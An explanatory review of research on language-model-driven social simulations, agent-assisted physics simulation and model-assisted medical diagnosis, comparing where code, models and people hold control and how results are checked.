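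For decades, simulations followed rules that researchers had written in code. *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, instead put 25 characters run by a language model into a hand-built village. *SOCIOVERSE2* (2026), by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, credits that project with being the first to show that such characters could spontaneously spread news, form relationships and organize joint activities.

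### The parts of a simulation and who can hold them

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulation into environment, agents (the simulated people), engine and evaluation.

| Part | What it settles | Who or what can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | What each person sees, and what their actions change | Code, or a model that narrates what happens |
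| Agents | How each person chooses, given a character, instructions and a memory | A rule in code, or a model |
| Engine | Who acts in each round, in what order and how often | Code |
| Evaluation | The starting scenario, surveys during the run and measures afterwards | The researcher, sometimes with a model's help |

The boundaries are often blurred in practice. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) points out that many simulations describe the world and its institutions only in text, so the prompt takes the place of the environment's rules. Separating the parts lets a researcher change one while holding the others fixed.

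One of Sarangi and colleagues' own experiments shows why this matters. They asked whether social media users take more actions when an algorithm picks their posts than when posts appear chronologically. Each simulated user ran on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and saw ten posts per round. With a limit of 12 actions per round, the choice of feed made no meaningful difference, because users came close to the limit with all of them. With a limit of 20, users averaged 16.9 actions with one algorithmic feed and 15.6 with the chronological one.

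More than 16 reactions to ten posts is implausible, so Sarangi and colleagues instructed the simulated users to behave more realistically. The strongest instructions, which asked users to reason before acting, cut activity to about two actions per round. The differences between feeds then narrowed or disappeared, although a larger model preserved more of them. A researcher who ran only one version could have reported an effect of the algorithm or no effect, depending on a number in the engine and a few lines in the prompt.

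The choice of model can matter as much. Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt an earlier simulation of echo chambers, in which people come to share their neighbours' opinions. In a version that imitated Twitter, the correlation between neighbours' opinions was 0.41 with GPT-4o-mini. With Qwen3.5-4B and the same kind of memory, it was −0.11, so no echo chamber formed.

### Schelling's neighbourhoods, by rule and by model

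The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known model of segregation in 1971. Households from two groups live on a grid with some empty cells, and each looks at its eight neighbouring cells. If a household needs at least 30% of its neighbours to be from its own group, it stays when 3 out of 8 are (37.5%) and moves to a random empty cell when only 2 are (25%).

The grid can separate into clusters even though every household accepts being in the minority. When a household leaves, its neighbours from the same group have a smaller share of similar neighbours, and some may drop below 30% and move too. Households that land among their own group stay there.

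Few households would want to move at the start. If the two groups are equally large, mixed at random and fill every cell around a household, each of its eight neighbours is similar with probability one half. Of the 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations, 1 has no similar neighbours, 8 have one and 28 have two. A household would want to move in only these 37 combinations, or about 14% of cases.

The rule takes one count and one comparison, and it gives the same answer whenever the count is the same. Zhang and colleagues write the general form as two equations:

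B = f(P, E)

Eₜ₊₁ = g(Eₜ, Bₜ)

Behaviour B is a function f of the population P and the environment E, and a second function, g, uses the behaviour in one round to update the environment for the next. In Schelling's model, f is the 30% rule and g moves the households. A researcher can replace f with a language model and leave everything else in code. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) uses a language model for only one local classification, so code still determines whether a household is happy and where it moves.

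A model's decision may vary with the wording of the question. "Three of your eight neighbours belong to your group" and "five of your eight neighbours belong to the other group" describe the same situation, but a model computes its answer from the words. Suppose it chooses to move 2% of the time after the first description and 10% after the second. Among 1,000 households that the rule would leave in place, that makes 20 or 100 needless moves per round, depending on the wording, so the simulated city never fully settles.

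The amount of computation differs even more. A simulation of 1,000 people over 100 rounds needs 100,000 decisions. A laptop can make them with the rule in about a second, since each takes perhaps ten simple operations. A model may need a separate call for each decision. Calls in SocioVerse2's simulation of Chicago averaged about 1,300 input tokens and 70 output tokens, so 100,000 such calls would take about 130 million input tokens and 7 million output tokens. A careful researcher would repeat the run several times.

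### What happens when models replace the rules

Zhang and colleagues ran ten classic simulations, including traffic jams, rumours, flocking and segregation, first with their original coded rules and then with a language model making the decisions. A score of 1 meant that a run's final measurements exactly matched the average of ten rule-based runs. Because many of the rules involve chance, single rule-based runs scored only 0.911. GPT-4o averaged 0.898, DeepSeek-V3 0.900 and Qwen3-235B 0.885.

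The averages don't show that the models were clearly weak at some tasks, including two that a few lines of code do perfectly. In a tournament of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where fixed strategies repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, the models scored well below the coded rules because any mistake changes a strategy's result. They also had trouble choosing exact headings for a flock.

Segregation was the most stable of the ten, with every model scoring close to the top of the scale. But the score used only the number of satisfied residents at the start and at the end, and by the calculation above, chance alone satisfies about 86% of them before anyone moves. If everyone is satisfied at the end of the rule-based runs, a simulation in which nobody moved would match the first number exactly and be 14% too low on the second, for a score of about 0.9. A high score is therefore weak evidence that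 the models produced the right clusters.

Classic examples pose a further difficulty. Barrie and Törnberg, whom Sarangi and colleagues cite, question whether such patterns emerge from the interaction or come from the model's training data. Textbooks describe Schelling's result, so a model may have already learned the expected outcome.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the model a richer account of each household, with a description of the street, the cost of moving and the household's patience. The final pattern was the same, but it took until round 18 for all residents to be satisfied, compared with round 12 when the model received only the rule's numbers. This experiment changed the content as well as the wording, so it does not show how much paraphrasing alone would matter. Its description puts 400 residents on a grid of 400 cells, which would leave no empty cells to move to, so one of those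 figures is probably wrong.

### Chicago with a model making the moves

In a harder test, SocioVerse2 started from the 2010 census of Chicago and represented the population as 19,235 households in 781 census tracts. The main measure was the dissimilarity index, roughly the share of one group that would have to move for two groups to be evenly spread. It was 0.835 for Black and White residents.

Zhang and colleagues moved 15% of the households at random, which lowered the index to 0.716. They then let DeepSeek-V3 decide which households moved, and where, for 15 rounds. The index rose to 0.782, recovering a little over half of the drop. Schelling's single-threshold rule, with households choosing the best tract on offer, reached 0.788 without a language model. Two more elaborate rules reached 0.839 and 0.875, but both separated Asian and White residents too strongly. With the language model,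 that separation was 0.435, compared with 0.434 in the census.

The model was only partly responsible for this result. In a smaller area, the index fell instead of rising when the prompt left out race. When Zhang and colleagues removed the coded limits on how many households could move, segregation rose past the census level, so the software determined where the process stopped. They also gave each type of household an ideal share of neighbours from its own group, taken from published studies, though they write that the groups' different preferences arose without a hand-coded rule.

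The run took about 275,000 model calls, even though similar households in the same tract shared a call. Calling the model separately for every household at both stages of the decision would have taken about 577,000.

### Mixing model-driven and rule-driven people

A simulation can save calls by using the language model only for the most important people. SocioVerse2 rebuilds one such design, by Mou, Wei and Huang, which simulates opinion on Twitter after events in the MeToo, abortion rights and Black Lives Matter movements. Each simulation has 1,000 users taken from real participants. A language model writes the posts of the 300 most influential and active users, and a simple formula updates the opinions of the other 700. Over 14 rounds of 12 hours each, this takes 4,200 model decisions instead of 14,000.

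After each round, the software scores the opinion in each influential user's post and copies it to a counterpart among the ordinary users, whose opinions shift in response. The ordinary users can't change the influential users' opinions.

Mou and colleagues tested five formulas on each of the three movements, with and without the model-driven users. Adding those users improved the correlation with real opinion over time in all 15 comparisons. The table gives the best correlation for each movement.

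| Movement | Rules only | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Abortion rights | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The improvement on abortion rights is slight, and no single formula worked best for every movement. Correlation also measures only whether two series rise and fall together. Some of the mixed populations that had the highest correlations were further from the real average opinion than others.

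Individual model-driven users matched the stance of their real counterparts 90% to 97% of the time. But their F1 score, which penalizes missing the rarer stances, was only between 0.34 and 0.37. If the score weights three stances equally, a program that assigned everyone the most common stance would get about 0.33. The high match rate may therefore reflect little more than majority support for a movement among the people who posted about it.

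In SocioVerse2, researchers keep control of the study even where models control the simulated people. A model can prepare the population, environment and code, but by default the system pauses after each stage so the researcher can review or edit the result. Zhang and colleagues did not compare studies with and without these edits, so the benefit is unmeasured.

### Whether simulated people stand for real ones

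The argument for using language models to simulate people is that a rule produces only the behaviour its author thought of. Schelling's households cannot respond to a new railway station unless someone adds stations to the rule and decides how much weight to give them. A language model can read a notice about the station and work out a response. In the Chicago run, a simulated White family accepted "some demographic discomfort" because the area was very safe, while a simulated Hispanic family gave weight to its social ties. Li and Tao mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where tens of thousands of agents reportedly developed forms of government and a religion.

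Li and Tao think such examples encourage the wrong conclusion. Developers train and test simulated people mainly for staying in character and sounding natural. A scientific simulation needs simulated people who change their decisions for the right reasons when conditions change. A convincing transcript is no evidence of that. A simulated voter might explain eloquently why a tax cut matters to a family like hers, then give the same explanation after the researcher changes her income so that the cut no longer applies.

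They also argue that making the simulated people more realistic would not be enough. The same population can behave very differently under different voting rules, prices or moderation policies, because these determine what people see and what they can gain. If a simulation models only conversation, researchers may attribute an effect to the people when it comes from the platform.

One objection is that spelling out the environment brings back the rigidity of older simulations and leaves the language model to describe events that code has already determined. Li and Tao acknowledge this tension but argue that leaving out explicit rules moves assumptions into prompts, turn-taking and default settings, where they are harder to find. The Chicago run supports both sides. Its limits on moving determined much of the outcome, but because they were in the code, Zhang and colleagues could remove them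 and measure the difference.

Li and Tao recommend changing one mechanism at a time to see whether the result moves in the expected direction, then changing things that should not matter, such as prompt wording, to see whether the result stays the same. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) had run tests of the first kind in March, in a simulation of the Chinese social network Weibo. They took 558 profiles and part of the follower network from real data, and used the model Qwen-8B to simulate each user.

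The experiment varied how many posts a user saw at once, from about 7 to 33. It also varied the prompt's description of other people's habits. One version had no such description, another described most responses as likes, and a third described most as reposts. Users could see the running counts of likes and reposts.

Users responded to a smaller share of posts when they saw more of them. For a post with a popularity score of zero, and with no mention of habits in the prompt, the estimated chance of a response fell from 5.8% in the shortest feed to 1.7% in the longest. Popular posts drew many more responses. When the prompt described reposting as normal and put its share of responses at 90%, reposts made up between 62% and 83% of responses, compared with less than 2% when the prompt didn't mention habits. Users therefore moved towards the stated norm but didn't match it.

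The directions of these effects agree with theories of attention and social influence. But the effect of longer feeds could also occur because a model that tends to react to only one or two posts per reply would respond to a smaller share of a longer list, whatever its attention was like. Peng and colleagues did not compare the strength of the effects with the behaviour of real Weibo users. They also found that a prompt without a norm produced mostly likes, some quotations and hardly any reposts, so even a control group reflects the model's habits.

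Some simulations make predictions that can be compared with real outcomes. In one SocioVerse2 study, 300 simulated manufacturers answered a monthly business survey, and Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting index with the official one over the 32 months after the model's knowledge cutoff. The average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming that the index would not change. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 58.6% of the time, against 51.7% for an estimate of market forecasts. Those percentages are consistent with 17 and 15 correct predictions out of 29, which would be a difference of two months.

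A simulation of an untried policy can't be checked against official figures. SocioVerse2 can instead replay a run up to a chosen round and then continue it twice, with the policy and without. A model that samples its answers could make the two continuations differ even without the policy, so a fair comparison needs several of each. Zhang and colleagues accept that the difference still holds only inside the simulation, and that a claim about real effects needs outside evidence.

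### A debris flow with a fixed sequence

Physical simulation divides the work differently, because established equations can determine what follows from each state. Engineers simulate debris flows, which are fast-moving mixtures of water, mud and rock, to predict how far they will travel and how hard they will hit a barrier. DualSPHysics, a free program for this, represents the material as many moving particles.

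Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation*, a separate team from SocioVerse2's, built a system around this program in May. They began by asking where control should sit. An engineer using DualSPHysics always runs the same programs in the same order, so they saw no reason to let a model choose the order each time. They put the sequence in code and used a model, GPT-5.4, only for preparing the input and analysing the output:

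1. The user describes the scene in words, with a sketch if that helps. The model turns this into an input file with the shapes, materials and settings.
2. Code generates the particles and draws a picture of them. The user can question the model, request changes or edit the file, and nothing further happens until the user approves.
3. Code runs the solver, which computes the motion. The model plays no part.
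4. Code converts the results into a readable format. The user then asks for measurements or images, and the model chooses tools or writes a program to produce them.

The third step relies on formulas such as the one for how strongly debris resists flowing. In simplified form:

stress = μ × rⁿ + y × (1 − e^(−m × r))

Here r is the rate at which neighbouring layers slide past each other, μ is how thick the material is, and y is the stress above which it flows freely. The numbers n and m set the shape of the curve. With μ = 10, n = 1, y = 100, r = 2 and a very large m, in consistent units, the stress is 20 + 100 = 120. The model or the user can choose the wrong numbers, but the wording of a prompt cannot change how the stress is calculated from them.

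Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five scenes, with three runs for each kind of input. They also repeated one scene with a clearer drawing. Of 33 first attempts at the input file, only 2 were right, both from sketches of the simplest scene. The table gives the average number of correction rounds before the shapes were acceptable.

| Scene | Words only | Sketch and words |
|---|---|---|
| Debris collapsing on flat ground | 1.3 | 0.3 |
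| Debris hitting a small barrier | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Debris leaving a sloping trench | 5 or more | 5 or more |
| Debris sliding onto another layer | 5 or more | 5 or more (4 with a clearer drawing) |
| Debris pushing six loose blocks | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The slopes caused the most trouble because the model had to define the debris along the slope and then rotate it into position. But the most common error, in 20 of the 33 first attempts, was simply making a wall too thin, often only one particle thick, which can let debris leak through. The documentation supplied to the model states a minimum thickness, but this rule was only advisory and the model kept breaking it. Code could probably count the layers and reject a thin wall before a person had to look at it.

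The second set of tests covered 19 analysis tasks, again with three runs each. An answer passed if it was right the first time or after a correction that required no expert knowledge from the user. All 24 runs that asked for a simple curve or an image passed. The pass rate was 11 of 15 for runs that involved sorting particles into groups, such as debris that went over a barrier and debris that leaked around it. It was lower for runs that calculated physical quantities (3 of 6) and for runs that depended on working out which surface or viewpoint the user meant (3 of 12).

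Every failed analysis succeeded once the user supplied the missing knowledge, but the user had to notice the problem first. In two runs, the model used the right formula for the force on a barrier but applied it to the wrong particles. The result was close to zero, which an engineer would distrust, but a force that was wrong by a third would be easier to miss.

### Simulation agents with more freedom

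Zhang and colleagues argue that a freer agent would waste tokens working out a sequence that never changes, and might get it wrong, but they did not test one. Others have built such agents for OpenFOAM, a widely used program for simulating fluids. *AutoFOAM* (2026) describes one that writes a simulation from a description in words, runs it, scores it and improves it without human help. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) puts a general coding agent in charge. The agent's prompt sets out the workflow, including an order never to stop before the simulation has run to its end, so the steps are advisory in Schabert and Peters' terms.

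Fluid simulation agents have much higher reported success rates than 2 in 33, but the figures are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues cite one agent, Foam-Agent, that succeeded on 83.6% of 110 tasks. OpenFOAM, however, describes space with a mesh instead of particles and comes with many worked examples. Some tests of these agents also mainly check whether the simulation runs, while the debris-flow test checked whether the shapes were right. According to *PhyNiKCE* (2026), the accuracy of earlier fluid agents fell to about 30% on complex cases from the scientific literature.

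*PhyNiKCE* also gives an example of how an agent can go wrong without any visible failure. A semantic search for a particular kind of uniform turbulence may return a worked example of a cyclone, because the words are related although the physics is incompatible. An agent that adapted the example might produce a simulation that runs without errors. In the debris-flow system, the user would have a chance to catch such a mistake at the approval stage, but would have to be present to do so.

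*CFD Forge* (2026) uses an agent but does not let it accept its own work. People define families of simulation in advance, each with permitted inputs, required checks and allowed corrections. The model matches a request to a family and helps interpret the results, while fixed checks determine whether the simulation passes. If it fails and no allowed correction helps, the run ends with a record of the decision. The system can refuse a bad result without a person, but only within the families that people have defined.

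| Arrangement | What to do next | What information the model sees | Which results to accept | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling by rule | Code, by the researcher's rule | No model involved | Code | Code |
| Model-driven residents | Model for each resident, code for the order | Code: the resident's character and surroundings | Code, by applying permitted moves | Code, after a set number of rounds |
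| Mixed population | Model for 300 users, formulas for 700 | Code: posts, news and past actions | Code | Code, after 14 rounds |
| Debris-flow system | Code for the sequence, model within set-up and analysis | User's words and sketch, plus documentation | User | Code for the solver, user for the rest |
| Coding agent for OpenFOAM | Model, advised by its prompt | Model, through the files it opens | Model | Model, advised by its prompt |
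| *CFD Forge* | Code, with the model interpreting | Code, from the request and the checks | Code, by fixed checks | Code |

### Why physics is easier to check

A physical simulation contains much of what is needed to check it. If a user asks for a block of debris 14.5 metres wide, a program can measure the block. Each particle keeps the same mass, so the total mass should not change unless material leaves the scene. An engineer can repeat the run with smaller particles and check whether the results converge. *EasyFoam* (2026) describes an agent that uses numerical checks to find and repair faults in its own simulations, although the agent still has difficulty meeting the specific requirements of each task.

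Engineers can also test the result by experiment. They can release slurry into a channel, measure how far it runs and repeat the test the next day. But nobody can return Chicago to 2010 and try a different housing policy. Any records of a society cover only one history, and there is no accepted equation for how a family weighs safety against its neighbours.

The advantage is limited because a solver computes the path of debris just as precisely when the yield stress is wrong, and only measurements of the material on the hillside can reveal the mistake. Zhang and colleagues scored the set-up and the analysis but did not compare their simulated flows with measured ones.

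## Medical diagnosis by physicians, models and both together

Medical diagnoses are easier to check than social simulations, because a biopsy or the later course of an illness often reveals what was wrong with a patient. Researchers can therefore give the same cases to physicians, models, and physicians who use a model, and score all three against a known answer.

Many earlier evaluations of medical AI presented the whole case at once and asked for a diagnosis. Physicians usually start with much less information. In a process called sequential diagnosis, they ask a question or order a test, revise the list of diseases that could explain the findings (the differential diagnosis), and repeat until they are sure enough to stop. Doing this well requires choosing among hundreds of possible questions and tests, as well as interpreting the results.

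### A test that releases one finding at a time

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this skill that its authors built at Microsoft from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. Each case starts with a few sentences, such as a report that a 52-year-old man is in hospital in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure. The physician or model taking the test can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

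A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only when the participant asks for it. If the published case lacks a test result, the gatekeeper generates a fictional result that fits the rest of the file, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

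Another model compares the final answer with the published one and counts it as correct if the difference would hardly change the patient's treatment. Software also estimates the cost as $300 for each visit plus what a large American health system charges for each test ordered.

### Five roles for one model

Microsoft's system for these cases is called MAI-DxO, short for MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator. It has a single language model play a panel of five doctors:

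- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with a probability for each, and updates it after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between the leading diseases.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests that would provide the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
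- Dr. Checklist checks that the tests have valid names and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or, if its certainty is above a threshold, give a diagnosis. In one version, a separate model call estimates what the tests would cost, and the panel can then cancel some of them.

One case involved a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, working alone, settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel, also running on o3, considered possible exposure to a toxin in the hospital in its first round. It asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test supported the diagnosis, and the total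 cost was $795.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains why the question was worth so much. Suppose the panel gives poisoning a probability of 10%. Suppose also that 90% of poisoned patients would admit to drinking sanitizer, and 1% of other patients would say they had. After a yes, the probability of poisoning is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.91

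If the answer is no, the probability falls to about 1%. A brain scan that would look the same under every explanation would leave the probability at 10%, whatever it cost. In MAI-DxO, the model playing Dr. Hypothesis produces the probabilities, so they may not follow this arithmetic.

The software controls less here than in a fixed pipeline, despite the name "orchestrator". It requires the model to consider a case from five angles, but the model still chooses the questions, interprets the answers and judges whether it is certain enough to stop. The debate resembles the multi-agent designs for question answering, except that each round can bring in new facts, so a better question can give the panel information that the model working alone never obtains.

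### What the panel adds to the model

The table compares o3 alone with three versions of MAI-DxO that also run on o3, over all 304 cases.

| Arrangement | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with another choosing the answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a budget correctly diagnosed about ten more cases than o3 alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only the version with several panels was clearly more accurate. The savings were much larger, at 40% without a budget and 69% with one.

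The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, and weaker models benefited more. Nori and colleagues suggest that an explicit list of possible diseases helps weaker models avoid settling on an answer too early. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues that fits this explanation. It found that models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diseases.

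It is less clear that the panel itself produced the savings. The prompt for o3 alone included an instruction to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis but didn't mention money, while MAI-DxO has a role devoted to cost. Part of the difference may come from asking the model to be economical. A fairer baseline would have included a sentence about cost, like the lines that Tran and Kiela added to their single agent's prompt.

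Running the model cost about 15 cents per case, so a hospital could afford many extra model calls to avoid one unnecessary scan. The tests that the calls lead to cost far more. Moving from the panel with a budget to several panels produces 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases but adds $4,788 to the cost of each case, or roughly $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That might be reasonable for a treatable cancer but hard to justify for an illness that would clear up anyway.

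### The comparison with physicians

For the 2025 version of the study, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain attempted the 56 most recent cases. Most worked in primary care, and the group's median experience was 12 years. On average, they diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly at a cost of $2,963 per case. The best physician got 41% right.

The physicians could not use search engines, because the published cases are online. They could not consult colleagues either, and in practice many would have referred such patients to a specialist. The low score therefore reflects both the difficulty of the cases and unusual working conditions.

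*Science* published a later version of the study on 22 October 2026, as Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This version includes physicians who could use textbooks and online references, and a second set of more typical cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes reports the main results in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

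| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | – |

Access to references raised the physicians' score on the complex cases by 14 points, which suggests that part of their disadvantage was a lack of information that a working physician would look up. They still scored less than half as high as MAI-DxO. Physicians did better on the emergency cases, scoring 47%, while MAI-DxO scored about the same as it had on the complex cases. The gap was therefore 33 points on the emergency cases, compared with 47 on the complex ones. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

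Most of this lead seems to come from the underlying model. In the 2025 results, o3 alone was 59 points ahead of the physicians, and MAI-DxO without a budget was 62 points ahead. The models attempted all 304 cases and the physicians only 56, but the models did at least as well on those 56. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) similarly reports that performance in the new study depended heavily on the model, and that the orchestrator's gains were limited on emergency cases. A hospital choosing between a better model and a better panel would probably gain more accuracy from the model, though the panel might save enough on tests to cover its cost.

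Another study in *Science* used records of real emergency patients. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model at three points, from the first assessment on arrival to admission to the hospital. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model matched and often outperformed physicians, and its correct diagnoses included a patient with lupus. These results reduce the worry that models do well only on cases a journal has edited for teaching.

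### Physicians who consult a model

In an early randomized trial, giving physicians access to GPT-4 made little difference to their diagnostic reasoning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Experts who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning, including the evidence for and against each possible disease and the proposed next steps.

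Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives an uncertainty range for the difference from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565, a difference that could be due to chance.

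Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians asked GPT-4 poor questions, held on to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test these explanations, but a little arithmetic shows how each could matter. Let a be the chance that the model's advice is right. Let u be the chance that the physician gives a wrong answer after right advice, and c the chance that the physician gives a right answer after wrong advice. Then

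accuracy together = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × c

A physician using a model's advice does better than the advice alone only when c/u is greater than a/(1 − a), where c is the share of wrong advice the physician corrects, u is the share of right advice the physician rejects, and a is the model's accuracy. If a physician corrects 30% of wrong advice and rejects 10% of right advice, working with a model that is right 60% of the time gives 66% accuracy, a gain of 6 points over the model alone. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same physician reaches 84%, a loss of 6 points, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to reject. To improve on that model, a physician would have to be more than nine times as likely to correct wrong advice as to reject right advice.

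Unused advice raises *u*. Misplaced trust lowers *c* and can make a physician miss something they would have caught alone. But a physician who followed every suggestion would score exactly as well as the advice, so trust alone cannot explain why the physicians in the trial did worse than GPT-4. Poor questions lower *a*. For example, if a physician describes a patient's confusion but leaves out the hand sanitizer missing from the room, the model has to answer a harder question than the one in the researchers' file.

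### Changing how they work together

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 that its developers had instructed to collaborate. The clinician and the model assessed the case independently. The model then described where the two agreed and disagreed, and commented on each point. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the model's assessment before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

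Clinicians averaged 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The order made no clear difference. The model alone scored 90%, not significantly different from either group that used it. The comparison may have helped by showing clinicians every disagreement, so that they had to consider advice they might otherwise have ignored. It also meant that the model's answer did not depend on what the clinician chose to ask. However, the control group had no model, so the trial cannot show how much better this workflow is than an ordinary chat with the same model.

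An ordinary chat did help physicians with a different task, deciding how to care for patients. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians made decisions about five cases, such as which treatments to choose and what further tests to plan. Half of them could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The physicians with access scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others and took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

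These physicians may have gained more than those in the 2024 trial because their task was different. A care plan can have many good parts, so a physician can add the model's suggestions without giving up their own, whereas accepting the model's diagnosis often means abandoning one's own.

| Arrangement | What to do next | What information the model sees | Which results to accept | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
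| Physician alone | Physician | No model involved | Physician | Physician |
| o3 alone | Model | Model, through its questions and tests | Model | Model |
| MAI-DxO | Model, after a debate that software requires | Model, through its questions and tests | Model, with one role challenging the rest | Model, above a certainty threshold |
| Physician with a chatbot | Physician | Physician, by typing it in | Physician | Physician |
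| Independent assessments, then a comparison | Researchers, by setting the order | The case and the clinician's assessment | Clinician | Clinician |

### When people and AI do better together

Diagnosis is one example of a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. It compared each human-AI combination with the better of the person alone and the AI system alone, which is a stricter standard than whether AI helps people.

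On average, combinations of people and AI systems did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points. The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. Both findings can be true because the AI system was often better than the people, who improved with its help but did not reach its level.

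A person and an AI system together tended to do better than either alone when the person was the more accurate of the two, and worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was more accurate. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task can apparently also tell when to rely on advice, which keeps u low and c high in the formula above.

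Combinations showed a loss on tasks where people chose among given options and did better on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so the evidence of a gain on those tasks is weaker than the evidence of a loss on decisions.

A diagnosis is a decision, and models now often outperform physicians on written cases. Both conditions therefore predict that a physician with a model will do worse than the model alone, as in the 2024 trial. The results for care plans, which physicians write themselves, fit the second condition. But the experiments in the meta-analysis date from before reasoning models, and few used a workflow designed around disagreements, so their average result does not show that a well-designed combination must do worse.

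If physicians will make the final decision in any case, a hospital needs to know whether a model improves their decisions, and the evidence on that is fairly encouraging. Physicians using a model may do worse than the model alone, but that matters only if the hospital could safely let the model act alone.

### What written cases leave out

In these trials, "the model alone" depended on a lot of human work. Someone had felt the patient's abdomen, noticed a rash, or decided that a vague complaint was worth recording. The gatekeeper in Microsoft's test provides such findings on request in clear clinical language. But a real patient who is frightened may give a misleading answer, and a physician may learn something from how they give it. Even the study of real emergency patients started from records written by hospital staff.

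Microsoft's complex cases also include no patients who are healthy or have harmless complaints, so they cannot be used to measure how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient does not have. If 5 of 1,000 people in a waiting room were seriously ill and the system raised a false alarm for 5% of the rest, it would send about 50 people for unnecessary tests while finding at most 5 who were seriously ill. The cost estimates include the price of tests but not pain, risk or delay.

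A study at Beth Israel Deaconess should fill some of these gaps. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the study will test how well the tool sorts emergency patients by urgency. Because the physicians will work independently, the study will not show how well they use the system's advice.

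These experiments use written cases, in which no patient can be harmed, so they also leave out responsibility. If a system working alone missed a cancer, the hospital, the developer and the physician on duty could each blame another. A physician who makes the final decision may have to answer for a mistake that began with the model. That gives physicians a reason to reject advice they cannot verify, even when following it would be right more often. Physicians in the trials may have ignored some advice out of this habit, and a better chatbot would not change the habit unless it also gave them a quick way to check its reasoning against the patient. Laws that require human oversight may keep a physician in charge whichever arrangement scores best.

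## Human approval of an agent's steps, in practice and in EU law

Hospitals leave the final decision to a person, and most organisations that use agents also pause them at certain points for a person to review their work. From the end of 2027, EU law will require that people can overrule AI systems used for sensitive purposes. The protection that human oversight gives depends on how often the person notices a mistake.

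### How far deployed agents go alone

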